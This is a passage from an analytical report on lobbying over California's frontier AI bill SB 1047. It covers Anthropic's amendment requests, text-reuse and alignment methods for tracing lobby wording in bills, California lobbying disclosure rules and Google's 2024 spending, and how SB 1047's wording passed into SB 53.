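The Assembly amended the bill once more on 22 August, the day after Anthropic wrote to Newsom. The marked-up text on CalMatters shows that the changes were mostly about the Board. The Speaker's two appointees now had to be academics with expertise in AI. No member could take instructions from anyone else, hold a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, or serve more than eight consecutive years.

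These amendments met none of Anthropic's remaining requests. One of them, the ban on financial interests, may have worked against the large developers. The Board still had a seat for someone from the AI industry, but the ban would have excluded anyone who owned shares in a regulated company, presumably including most senior employees of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The public record does not show who proposed the ban.

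Request matching works less well for the bill's other prominent critics. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported that OpenAI preferred federal rules. No amendment to a California bill could satisfy that request, except perhaps one that postponed the bill until Congress acted. To test the claim that Wiener made concessions to OpenAI, Google and Meta, a researcher would need each company's dated requests for particular changes and would compare them with the July and August texts, as with Anthropic's requests.

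Members of Congress pose the same problem. KQED reported that several Democrats in California's delegation had called on Newsom to veto the bill, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had come out against it. They were asking for a veto rather than amendments, so a count of adopted amendments would give them a score of zero, even though the Democrats who wrote to Newsom got what they wanted.

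## What can text-matching software detect?

Researchers can check Anthropic's fifteen requests against SB 1047 by hand, but they need software to find a lobby's wording in the tens of thousands of bills that American state legislatures consider each year. The software looks for shared wording, known as text reuse. It finds copied clauses well, but it would probably have missed most of what Anthropic won in August 2024.

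### Counting shared phrases

The simplest method cuts each document into overlapping sequences of, say, ten words and lists the sequences that appear in both. SB 1047's first computing threshold shares fifteen consecutive words with President Biden's executive order, so it would produce six matches (words 1–10, 2–11 and so on up to 6–15). The seventeen shared words about cloud customers' means of payment would produce eight.

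Matching ten-word sequences is fast because a computer can look up each one in an index instead of comparing every pair of documents. But it misses a copied clause if the drafter has changed one word in every nine, because no ten-word sequence is left intact.

### Scoring an alignment

The Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences, can match passages despite small changes in wording. It looks for the best-matching stretch in two texts by adding points for each matching word and deducting points for each mismatch or gap. A gap occurs where one text has a word with no counterpart in the other.

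Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, illustrate it with bills from Alaska and North Carolina on the same Compact for a Balanced Budget. They give 3 points for a match and deduct 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap. On those values, the two clauses score as follows:

| Alaska | North Carolina | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| is amended by adding | is amended by adding | +12 | 12 |
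| (gap) | a | −3 | 9 |
| new | new | +3 | 12 |
| sections | article | −2 | 10 |
| to read: article | to read: article | +9 | 19 |
| 6 | 80 | −2 | 17 |
| compact for a balanced budget | compact for a balanced budget | +15 | 32 |

The longest run of identical words here is five, so a search for shared ten-word sequences would find nothing. The alignment has thirteen matching words and scores 32. It would have scored 45 if North Carolina had copied all fifteen of Alaska's words exactly.

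To find the best stretch, the program fills in a grid like the one for comparing two versions of a bill, but with a different rule. Each cell, M(i, j), holds the highest score of any matching stretch that ends at word i of one text and word j of the other:

M(i, j) = max { 0, M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 3, M(i, j−1) − 3 }

Here s is 3 if the two words match and −2 if they don't. The last two options skip a word in one of the texts. The zero lets the program give up on a poor stretch and start afresh at any point, so one copied page can stand out in a 900-page bill. This is the corner of the grid where the clauses begin to match, with Alaska's words down the side:

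| | is | amended | by | adding | a | new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **is** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **amended** | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **by** | 0 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| **adding** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| **new** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

The score climbs diagonally to 12 at "adding", drops to 9 as the program skips North Carolina's extra "a", and returns to 12 at "new". Once the grid is full, the program finds the highest cell, 32, and traces the path back until it reaches a zero. Unlike this example, Linder and colleagues subtract more points for the first word of a gap than for later ones, because inserting a long phrase is still only one edit.

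### Why a letter scores low

Suppose the Battery Guild, an invented trade group, had written, "We ask the senator to extend the deadline for reporting battery fires from 24 hours to 72 hours." The amended bill then reads, "A manufacturer shall notify the department within 72 hours of learning of a fire involving a battery it has sold."

A reader can see that the clause grants the request, but the best alignment is "72 hours", which scores 6. The stock phrase "is amended by adding" scores 12 on its own, and the median score among the 225 million alignments that Linder and colleagues computed was 18. A cut-off low enough to flag the Guild's letter would also flag almost everything else.

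Letters score low against the bill's text because they describe a change, which drafters then put into statutory language. Even figures can fail to match. SB 1047's final text has "ten million dollars", which shares only the word "million" with a letter that asks for "$10 million". Anthropic listed its requests as instructions for changing the bill, so text-matching software would probably detect few of the requests that the legislature adopted. It would do much better with a letter that enclosed a draft clause.

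Letters can also produce false matches, because they quote the bill they criticise. If the next version keeps the quoted words, the letter will match it, although both took those words from the old version. A researcher can avoid this by comparing the letter only with the wording that the new version added.

### Searching half a million bills

Text matching works best with model bills, which lobby groups write for legislators to introduce. The *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool from the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, compares more than 500,000 state bills with one another and with about 2,400 pieces of model legislation. Aligning every pair could take thousands of years, so a search engine first picks the 100 documents most similar to each bill, and the program aligns only those.

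*The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) describes a tool that gives 2 points for each matching word and deducts 1 for each mismatch or gap. Its makers found decent matches only above a score of 100, which takes at least 50 matching words. One of the best matches paired a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill with a 2012 Louisiana bill. The two differed mostly in spelling and in details such as "16" for "sixteen". The tool found 45,405 cases of reuse between bills and 14,137 between model legislation and bills. These matches are leads for a person to check, and they omit any model bill that its writers kept private.

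For *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin digitised nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group and compared them with state bills from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 introduced bills (about 0.8 per cent of all introduced bills) and 1,573 enacted bills (about 0.7 per cent of all enacted bills) from the proposals. The similar shares suggest that these bills passed about as often as others. The estimate covers bills that shared the group's concepts as well as those that shared its language, so some of the 1,573 laws may not contain the group's text.

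Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, used text similarity to test whether each state's law was closer to those of early adopters or to an interest group's model bill. They studied self-defence laws and restrictions on insurance cover for abortion, and found that the model bills played a central role. Similar state laws are usually explained by states learning from each other, and a study that recorded only which states had adopted a policy, and when, could not have distinguished that from the influence of a model bill.

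*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2019) examined twelve policies that spread across the states and concluded that less professional legislatures were more likely to copy wording, while those with more resources could rework it. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin likewise found more business-backed bills in legislatures with few staff and short sessions. California has a full-time legislature, and its drafting office may reword what outsiders submit, so a lack of copied text in a California bill would be weak evidence that no lobby had shaped it.

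### How often the matches are right

A matching program's precision is the share of its matches that are real, and its recall is the share of real matches that it finds. Two careful tests of text alignment on legislation gave very different figures for recall.

In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) studied the Affordable Care Act, the American health-care law of 2010. They split every bill from the Congress that passed it into sections, which gave 7.2 billion pairs of sections to compare. They kept the 1.6 million pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences and aligned each pair character by character, scoring 2 points for a match, −1 for a mismatch, −5 for starting a gap and −0.5 for continuing it.

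Annotators checked 3,400 of the resulting alignments by hand for a shared "policy idea", which Wilkerson and colleagues defined as a grant of legal authority. A cut-off score of 1,046, combined with a filter for stock language, gave a recall of 97.3 per cent and a precision of 65 per cent, so about a third of the matches were false. Most of the false matches were stock language that the filter had missed.

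The recall figure is less impressive than it looks, because the annotators' sample came from the longer half of the alignments, all of which had already passed the ten-word filter. A thoroughly reworded provision would not have been in the sample, so missing it would not have lowered recall. The cut-off score of 1,046 is also demanding. At 2 points a character, it requires at least 523 matching characters, or roughly a paragraph. SB 1047's seventeen words on means of payment would fall far short on their own, although the program might join them to the similar wording on either side.

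In a harder test, Linder and colleagues used 1,000 bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had sorted into tables by policy, and checked whether high-scoring pairs came from the same table. Pairs that scored well above 100 usually did, so precision was high at those scores, but recall was close to zero because nearly all same-table pairs scored lower. On a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, alignment scored 0.17, a simpler comparison of vocabulary 0.15 and random guessing 0.06.

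This test may be too hard, because two bills can belong in the same table even if neither borrowed from the other. But it is closer to what people ask about lobbying, since an organisation can get its policy into a bill in someone else's words. Both tests suggest that a long match is worth investigating and that finding none proves little.

Alignment can also add to a bill's official history, as the health-care study shows. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of those bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law. The earliest match for the law's nursing-home rules was a bill from the Republican senator Charles Grassley.

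The law's requirement that employers give nursing mothers time to express milk matched two identical bills, one from Senator Jeff Merkley and one from Representative Carolyn Maloney. The text alone can't show which of them had the idea. Maloney's website describes the provision as part of their bill and says she worked with Merkley to pass it. That account is better evidence of how the provision got into the law than any alignment score.

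### Stock language and common sources

Bills are full of phrases that nobody would call borrowed, such as enacting formulas, reporting requirements and "is amended by adding". Wilkerson and colleagues ignored ten-word sequences that occurred more than 100 times and trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples to remove other stock language. Linder and colleagues did not sort text into stock and original. They reduced each score in proportion to how ordinary the matching words were:

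adjusted score = S × (1 − c)

S is the original score, and c is the average similarity in vocabulary between the matching passage and 1,000 random passages, on a scale from 0 to 1. If c were 0.6 for the Alaska and North Carolina clauses, their score would fall from 32 to 12.8. This method needs no hand-labelling, but it could also lower the score of a company's clause that many legislatures had already copied.

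Shared legal definitions, such as the NIST wording in SB 1047, cause a similar problem and can be harder to filter out because they may be long and rare. Researchers can address this by searching for the phrase in older statutes, executive orders and standards before crediting anyone with it.

Sometimes the common source is an unpublished template. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (2016) describes LobbyBack, a program that groups bills with shared text and reconstructs the version they probably came from. In tests it accurately reproduced known model legislation. But the reconstruction doesn't identify who wrote the template, and similar bills could also come from one state's law.

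An alignment score is the same whichever document came first, so it doesn't show which one copied the other. Publication dates help, but drafts can circulate for months before publication. Wilkerson and colleagues had an unusually clear case because the bill that became the health-care law dealt with mortgages for service members until the Senate replaced its text. Most laws are harder to trace, because an early version could have influenced the bills that the final law resembles. A copying error, like the apparent one in SB 1047's network speed, can be better evidence than dates.

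### Workday and the hiring bills

The best-documented case of a company supplying wording for state AI bills involves Workday, which sells software for managing staff and screening job applicants. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported on a confidential Workday model bill and found closely similar language in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. One shared line limited the rules to tools designed to be the "controlling factor" in a decision such as hiring. Critics called this a loophole because an employer could avoid the rules by saying that a person made the final decision.

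In three states, there was evidence of Workday's involvement beyond the text of the bills. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut said he had considered Workday's ideas after the company sent him its model bill. Representative Clyde Shavers of Washington said he had collaborated with Workday and other technology companies. In California, a press release for Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill quoted a Workday executive who was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island.

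Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) tested the pattern with software in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*. Working for Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), they collected 1,804 state and federal bills on AI from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. They compared these with three model bills, one each from Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). They counted a bill as highly similar if it had close matches for at least ten of a model bill's sentences. A close match scored 80 per cent or more on a similarity measure based on the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other.

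| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the similar bills appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois, California, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Washington |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York, Washington |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

The search found a bill from Oklahoma that The Record had not listed, but it missed Connecticut's, even though Maroney had confirmed receiving the model. Connecticut's bill may have borrowed fewer than ten sentences. Pham and colleagues compared only the latest version of each bill, so they would miss wording that a legislature had since removed. They also cut bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around AI-related terms, keeping an average of 23 per cent of the text.

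The matches in Illinois and Rhode Island don't contradict Workday's denial. Maroney leads a group of legislators from several states who try to make their AI bills consistent, and his earlier privacy bill became a model for other states. A legislator in Rhode Island could have taken Workday's wording from a colleague elsewhere without dealing with the company.

It can also be unclear which of two matching texts came first. Three bills from 2023 resemble Workday's model bill, which became public only in 2024. Pham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the company had already shared its text with legislators or had drawn on those bills when writing it.

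They suggest that press coverage and opposition may partly explain the drop in 2025. But the figures cover only part of that year, and legislators could have kept the policy while changing the words. The makers of the Legislative Influence Detector acknowledge that it misses bills rewritten to avoid detection. Opposition continued in 2026, when the Communications Workers of America union listed the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation to watch for (CWA, 2026).

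The software worked better on the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. The bill's sentences matched the Lawyers' Committee's model almost one for one and in the same order, except that the bill lacked the section on data security. The Committee had published its model nine months earlier and endorsed the bill, so the bill's drafters almost certainly copied from the model. The ACLU also endorsed the bill, and one of its lawyers criticised Workday's model in The Record, but anyone can repeat the text comparison.

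None of the three models deals with catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI systems. The study therefore offers no evidence about where SB 1047's wording came from, although the method would work if an early draft by one of the bill's sponsors became available.

### Matching by meaning

Newer methods try to recognise reworded provisions. Many convert each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) uses embeddings and exact phrases to compare states' advice to schools. It counts a similarity of at least 0.80 as a close paraphrase, 0.90 as a near-duplicate and 0.98 as verbatim. One example shows copying between a template from the organisation TeachAI and guidance from West Virginia and Utah, but the overall counts do not indicate who copied whom.

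*Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (Kim, Griggs and colleagues, 2021) compared language models with Smith-Waterman alignment. Annotators sorted 4,721 pairs of subsections from congressional bills into five classes, from identical to unrelated, and the researchers trained language models to do the same. The best models had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, of about 77, compared with 37.7 for Smith-Waterman. Adding artificially altered bill text to the training data raised the best score to 79.9.

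The comparison is a little unfair to alignment, because it had to sort pairs into five classes using a single score. The gap was also smaller on whole sections from the health-care study, where the language model classified 52.4 per cent of pairs correctly and alignment 42.8 per cent.

The language model scored 96.9 on identical subsections but only 51.9, its lowest score, on "partially related" ones, which share less than half their text and perhaps one or two policy ideas. This class matters most for lobbying because a clause that grants part of a request often falls into it. Human annotators also agreed least about this class. Current models are far stronger than the five-year-old ones tested and would probably do better, but the disagreement among annotators suggests that some of these cases have no clear answer.

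Large language models can now attempt request matching. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a system for Greek legislation in which Llama 3.3 extracts promises from ministers' speeches, looks for each one in the enacted law, and labels it fulfilled, deferred or contradicted. This would be close to the method used on Anthropic's letter if the system took a lobbyist's letter instead of a speech and added the label "partly adopted". The model is instructed to rely only on the texts supplied, which, according to the paper, prevents it from making things up. It could still misread a clause, so a researcher would need to check a sample of its labels against human coders' labels.

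*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for comparing research papers, uses a language model to find similar passages of thirty words or more and label them as direct copying or paraphrase. The program then checks that both passages appear in the papers, and leaves the judgement to a person. If used on bills, this check would catch an invented quotation, but not a wrong claim that two genuine passages mean the same thing.

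Software can also find documents worth comparing. In *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025), a language model searches summaries of more than 80,000 congressional bills by meaning, then looks up whether each relevant bill became law. Summaries are enough to find bills on the same subject, but they omit the wording that would show a common source.

Even a program that recognised every paraphrase wouldn't establish who shaped a bill's text, because people can easily arrive at the same idea independently. It would match the August amendments to Anthropic's objection to criminal penalties and, equally well, to the California Chamber of Commerce's earlier objection.

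## What do lobbying disclosures show about a bill's wording?

Lobbying disclosures can show whether an organisation was in contact with the state government about a bill. Shared wording alone can't establish this, because two texts can match even if their writers never spoke to each other. The disclosures are much less useful for finding out who wanted which clause. California voters created the disclosure system in 1974 to bring payments for political influence into the open.

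### What California's forms contain

An organisation that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm reports to the Secretary of State every quarter on Form 635. The lobbying firm reports separately on Form 625. An organisation with no lobbyist files Form 645 for any quarter in which it spends $5,000 or more to influence state decisions. All three reports are due at the end of the month after the quarter.

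Form 635 has totals for the organisation's own lobbyists, outside lobbying firms, meals and other benefits given to officials, and "other payments to influence". The last includes advertising, polling and campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators. According to *Lobbying* (2016), a fact sheet from California's Fair Political Practices Commission, a company must itemise such payments if they total $2,500 or more to one recipient, and give a code for their main purpose.

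The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 86116*, requires only "a description of the specific lobbying interests of the filer". The FPPC is stricter in its *Lobbying Manual* (2019), which tells filers to list the bills they "actively lobbied", meaning that someone contacted an official to influence the bill or had instructions to do so. Filers should leave out bills they only monitored and bills that died before the quarter began.

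The manual includes completed forms for an invented California Care Providers' Association. The association reports spending $116,556.96 in the quarter and lists five bills and a regulation. It names a senator for whom it bought a $22.40 dinner, but doesn't report what they discussed. Its lobbying firm reports receiving $9,000 from the association for work on AB 12, AB 58 and AB 268, and $10,000 from another client for AB 268 and SB 243. The firm's income from AB 268 could therefore be anything from a few dollars to almost $19,000. Neither form shows whether the two clients wanted to pass the bill, block it or change it.

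| What a researcher might want to know | What the California reports contain |
|---|---|
| Which bills the organisation lobbied on | Bill numbers, or a description |
| Whether it supported or opposed them | Nothing |
| How much it spent on each bill | Nothing, only totals for the quarter |
| Which clause it wanted to change, and how | Nothing |
| Which legislators or staff it met | Nothing, unless it paid for a meal or other benefit |
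| Whom it paid | Lobbying firms, and other recipients of $2,500 or more |

Payment code L covers drafting, but also research, monitoring and advice on strategy. It applies only to a lobbying firm that has no authority to contact officials for the client on the matter. If a firm writes a clause and takes it to a senator, the client simply reports the firm's fee.

The rules treat drafting as part of the legislative process. In a guide for nonprofits, the Alliance for Justice (2023) includes "drafting" and "modification" in its definition of legislative action. Lobbying on the first text of SB 1047 could therefore have been reportable before February 2024. But the bill had no number yet, so a report could have identified it only by a description or by the number of Wiener's earlier outline, SB 294.

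The rules also make an exception for subject experts. According to the FPPC, a company employee who talks to an official as a subject expert is not engaging in "direct communication" if one of the company's registered lobbyists is present. An AI researcher could suggest the wording of a definition at such a meeting without becoming a lobbyist. The company's report should still list the bill if the lobbyist tried to influence it.

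Federal reports have some of the same gaps, because the form has no space for a position or for spending per bill. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* uses this form, which is standard for both houses of Congress. A 1995 law requires it to list a total for the quarter, the issues and bills lobbied on, the lobbyists' names, and the houses or agencies they contacted. In New York, lobbyists report every two months and must identify whom they lobbied. Colorado requires lobbyists to state whether a client supports a bill, opposes it, wants to amend it or is only monitoring it. That would show which side a company was on, but "wants to amend" doesn't identify which clause the client wants to change.

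### Google's $10.7 million

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023. It had spent a total of $6.2 million from 2005 to 2023, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). Google opposed SB 1047, which went through its last amendments, final votes and veto in that quarter of 2024. But CalMatters (2024) found that the company's report listed more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies, with no breakdown of the spending, so the report doesn't show how much of the $10.7 million went toward opposing SB 1047.

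Most of the money went into a fight over two other bills, both meant to fund journalism. AB 886 would have made large technology platforms pay California news outlets a fee or negotiate with them over the use of their work, and a Senate bill would have charged the platforms to fund journalism. Google gave $7 million to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. CalMatters (2024) reported in another analysis of the filings that the two associations spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran advertisements against the journalism bills.

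| Google's report, July to September 2024 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Total | 10.70 |
| Paid to the Computer and Communications Industry Association | −7.00 |
| Paid to the California Taxpayers Association | −2.75 |
| Everything else | 0.95 |

Google could therefore have reported spending at most about $950,000 on direct lobbying that quarter, for all the listed bills and agencies together. The ceiling may be slightly higher, because the total was a little over $10.7 million. The amount for SB 1047 could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full $950,000. There is no reason to think Google divided the money equally among 30 bills, which would have been about $32,000 each.

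The remaining $950,000 was still 3.6 times Google's quarterly average of $261,000 over the previous two quarters. SB 1047 might explain part of that increase, but so might AB 886 or the many other bills that come to a vote at the end of a session.

Wiener played down Google's lobbying on his bill. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he told CalMatters, and the company's opposition was "much more online and on social media". If Google had lobbied heavily in the Capitol, he would have heard about it from colleagues, though not about every conversation. Online opposition may also barely appear in the reports. An employee's salary counts only if they spend at least 10 per cent of a month's working time trying to influence state decisions, so an executive could post against a bill every day without adding to the reported total.

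The public can see where the $9.75 million went because of a rule that took effect in 2016. Before then, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Spotlight on Lobbyist Employers* (2016), organisations had to report only the total of their "other payments", not who received them. Under the old rule, Google's report would not have listed the two associations as recipients, and the mistaken reading of the $10.7 million would have been harder to correct.

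In August, Buffy Wicks, who carried AB 886, announced a deal under which Google would help pay for local newsrooms and an AI accelerator. That same month, the Appropriations Committee, which she chaired, rewrote SB 1047. Lobbying reports can't show whether the two negotiations affected each other, because California doesn't require organisations to disclose which offices or staff their lobbyists met (CalMatters, 2025).

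Google also gave $107,500 on 13 September to the campaigns of the lieutenant governor and 39 legislators, including Wicks. SB 1047 had last been amended three weeks earlier. The donations could have influenced the wording only if legislators had expected them, and the filings contain no evidence of that.

### Who reported lobbying on SB 1047

A researcher can start with the state's list of registered employers, the FPPC's *Lobbyist Employers* (2023). It gives names and identification numbers but no bills, so the researcher then has to search each organisation's quarterly reports for "SB 1047". The California Target Book, a political reference service, gathers filings that mention a given bill number. It warns that the filings don't identify the legislative session, so a search can also turn up reports about an older bill with the same number.

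Lobbying reports can also list dead bills. TechEquity Collaborative listed SB 1047 in its report for January to March 2025, months after the veto, although the FPPC tells filers to omit dead bills. The report also listed SB 892 and AB 3211, so TechEquity may have copied its list from an earlier quarter. Anyone counting every filer that named SB 1047 would wrongly include this entry as lobbying on the bill in 2025.

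For the decisive summer quarter, CalMatters reported that Google had spent some of its lobbying money fighting SB 1047. It gave totals of more than $918,000 for Amazon and nearly $366,000 for Meta, but did not say how much of either went towards the bill. Meta publicly opposed the bill, and its total is the most it could have reported spending on SB 1047 in those months. Amazon's total doesn't show whether it lobbied on the bill at all.

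Committee analyses include some of the positions that lobbying forms omit, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's list of opponents doesn't include Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator. If either investor's spring lobbying report named SB 1047, that would be new evidence that the investor had contacted officials while the text was changing. But the report wouldn't include what the investor asked for, so a researcher couldn't compare its requests with the amendments.

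For the three sponsors, the reports for late 2023 and early 2024 matter most, because they cover the months when someone turned Wiener's outline into a full bill. If the Action Fund's report for the last quarter of 2023 listed AI legislation, it would show that the group's contact with officials began before the bill was public. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the first quarter in which each listed the bill would help date their involvement.

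A company's disclosures can also omit the number of a bill it was involved with, because it may have left the lobbying to a trade association. The FPPC's rule on itemising ordinary dues to organisations that lobby applies to government agencies, so a technology company's dues to TechNet or the Chamber of Progress would probably not appear as a separate payment.

### What the dates can add

California's reports divide the life of SB 1047 into three periods:

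| Quarter of 2024 | What happened to the text | Reports due |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Introduction and one amended version | 30 April |
| April to June | Six amended versions | 31 July |
| July to September | Three amended versions, the final text and the veto | 31 October |

Quarterly disclosures are too coarse to connect lobbying with most amendments. A company that listed SB 1047 for the third quarter would file the same entry whether it lobbied the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, negotiated over the August rewrite, or contacted only the governor's office in September. Anthropic's letter of 23 July is far more informative because it is dated and lists the changes the company wanted.

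The reports are more useful for ruling out direct lobbying as the cause of a change. The benchmark test for covered models was gone from SB 1047 by 5 June. Suppose a newspaper credited a company with that change, but the company first listed the bill in its third-quarter report. If its reports were accurate, the company had not lobbied directly on the bill when Wiener removed the test. The newspaper would then need evidence that the company had worked through an association or influenced Wiener in some other way.

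The third-quarter lobbying reports were due on 31 October, two months after the legislature's final votes on SB 1047 and a month after the veto, so nobody could have used them while the bill was pending. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 459* (2022), Senator Ben Allen, who carried a bill to reform the disclosure system, argued that reports on the year's most intense lobbying arrive after the legislature and governor have made their decisions.

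Under SB 459, which became law in 2022, an organisation that hires a new lobbying firm for $5,000 or more in the last 60 days before the legislature adjourns must report this within 48 hours and identify the bills involved. Anyone who spends $5,000 or more in a quarter on advertisements about a bill must report it within 72 hours and state the position taken in them (FPPC, *Sections of the Political Reform Act with a Future Operative Date*, 2025).

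These rules are not yet in force and will begin one year after the state certifies a new online filing system. The California Secretary of State's *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System (CARS) Project* now lists the system's launch date as 16 February 2027, so the rules are unlikely to apply before February 2028. *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years* (Lathan, 2026) reports that the state approved the system in 2016, expected it within three years, and now projects a cost of $92 million.

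The new rules would have made only a modest difference to SB 1047. A company would have had two days to disclose hiring an extra lobbying firm in July 2024, but that deadline would not have applied if it used its existing lobbyists. The California Clean Money Campaign supported SB 459 partly because the current reports make working out positions "a needless guessing game". But SB 459 requires disclosure of positions only for advertisements, so readers will still have to guess them for ordinary lobbying.

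The Institute of Governmental Advocates, the lobbyists' association, opposed the change. It argued that vague disclosure rules infringe the constitutional right to petition the government, and that the existing reports already give the public detailed financial information. The reports do give that information, but this doesn't address the Clean Money Campaign's complaint, which was about positions rather than money.

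### Lobbying and the fate of bills

CalMatters tried to measure how often lobbying succeeds in California by comparing the positions that organisations took on bills in the 2023–24 session with what happened to those bills. It took the positions from its own Digital Democracy database because the state's forms don't record them. It counted lobbying as successful when an organisation supported a bill that passed the legislature or opposed one that failed there. By this measure, corporate lobbying succeeded about 60 per cent of the time.

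The figures for individual organisations suggest that spending more doesn't reliably bring more success:

| Organisation | Reported spending in 2024 | Success rate, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Western States Petroleum Association | More than $17.3 million | About two-thirds, on 18 bills |
| Pacific Gas & Electric | Nearly $3.6 million | 31 of 45 bills |
| Service Employees International Union | Nearly $3.4 million | Nearly 70 per cent, on hundreds of bills |
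| California Teachers Association | More than $3.1 million | Nearly 70 per cent, on hundreds of bills |

The oil association spent almost five times as much as Pacific Gas & Electric and had about the same success rate. But it may have faced harder fights, and it spent some of the money on a special session about gas prices. The analysis also can't show what would have happened without lobbying. An organisation that supports popular bills will have a high success rate even if it changes nobody's mind.

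SB 1047 shows another weakness in CalMatters' rule, which counts passage by the legislature and ignores vetoes. The legislature passed the bill, so under the rule its supporters succeeded and Google, an opponent, failed. Yet CalMatters wrote in the same article that Google "got its way" on AI regulation, which is the more natural description. A study that used the governor's decision instead would reverse the result, even though Google's actions were the same.

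Neither measure counts amendments. A company that opposed SB 1047 but persuaded Wiener to remove a clause would get no credit for it under CalMatters' rule. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist who teaches law, told CalMatters that a difficult bill can take six or seven years to pass, and that its supporters would seem to have failed every year until then. Many of them would presumably have won changes to the text in those years.

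Studying wording would require a different design. Researchers could collect dated requests from many organisations, check whether the next version of the bill adopted each one, and compare organisations that reported lobbying that quarter with those that only wrote letters. If the lobbying organisations had a larger share of their requests adopted, lobbying might be the reason. But organisations may spend more on lobbying when they think they can win, so this comparison would not prove that lobbying changed the text.

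### Record spending on AI

Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). They earned $37.2 million of it in the last quarter, a record and 38 per cent more than a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, and OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the largest increases.

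These figures show growing interest in federal AI policy, but not who influenced a clause, because a total rises when firms gain clients, charge higher fees or lobby on more bills. Federal lobbying spending in 2025 also can't have affected the text of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California's lobbying totals cover all subjects, not just AI, and vary widely depending on which spending is counted. For the third quarter of 2024, CalMatters counted nearly $168 million in lobbying expenses. Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms topped $550 million through 21 months* (2024) gave $84 million for the same quarter because it included only payments to lobbying firms, not spending on organisations' own lobbyists. Capitol Weekly also warned that filers often amend their reports, which changes the totals.

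CalMatters' figure includes some money twice. Google reported its $7 million payment to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the association reported the money again when it spent it. For all of 2024, CalMatters counted about $540 million, up more than 10 per cent from 2023. Francesco Trebbi, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this was normal for a state with such a large economy.

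Heavy lobbying spending doesn't have to involve a bill. The electricity company PacifiCorp reported more than $13.4 million in 2024, about 30 times its yearly average, but it was lobbying for a rate increase and took no public position on any bill that year. A detailed letter to a committee costs very little to write, so Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 would have added hardly anything to a lobbying total. Yet the letter is much better evidence than a spending figure of what the company wanted the bill to say.

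## How did wording pass from SB 1047 into later frontier AI laws?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. Scott Wiener carried both bills, which explains how wording from the first got into the second. The harder questions are why he kept some passages and dropped others, and why several requests that failed in 2024 succeeded in 2025. New York then used SB 53 to rewrite its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

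### What SB 53 kept

The CalCompute section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is nearly a copy of the one in SB 1047. Both bills require a consortium to write a seven-part report on how to set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The descriptions of five parts match word for word, and the other two differ only in that SB 53 has "recommendations for" instead of "recommendations on". The report is due a year later than under SB 1047, and the consortium's 14 seats now go to fixed numbers of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts.

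Outside that section, Wiener kept shorter pieces of the old text and often changed what they did:

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety plan | "documented technical and organizational protocols that meet both of the following criteria" | "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" |
| Publishing the plan | "Conspicuously publish a copy of the redacted safety and security protocol" | "clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website a frontier AI framework" |
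| Crimes by a model | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
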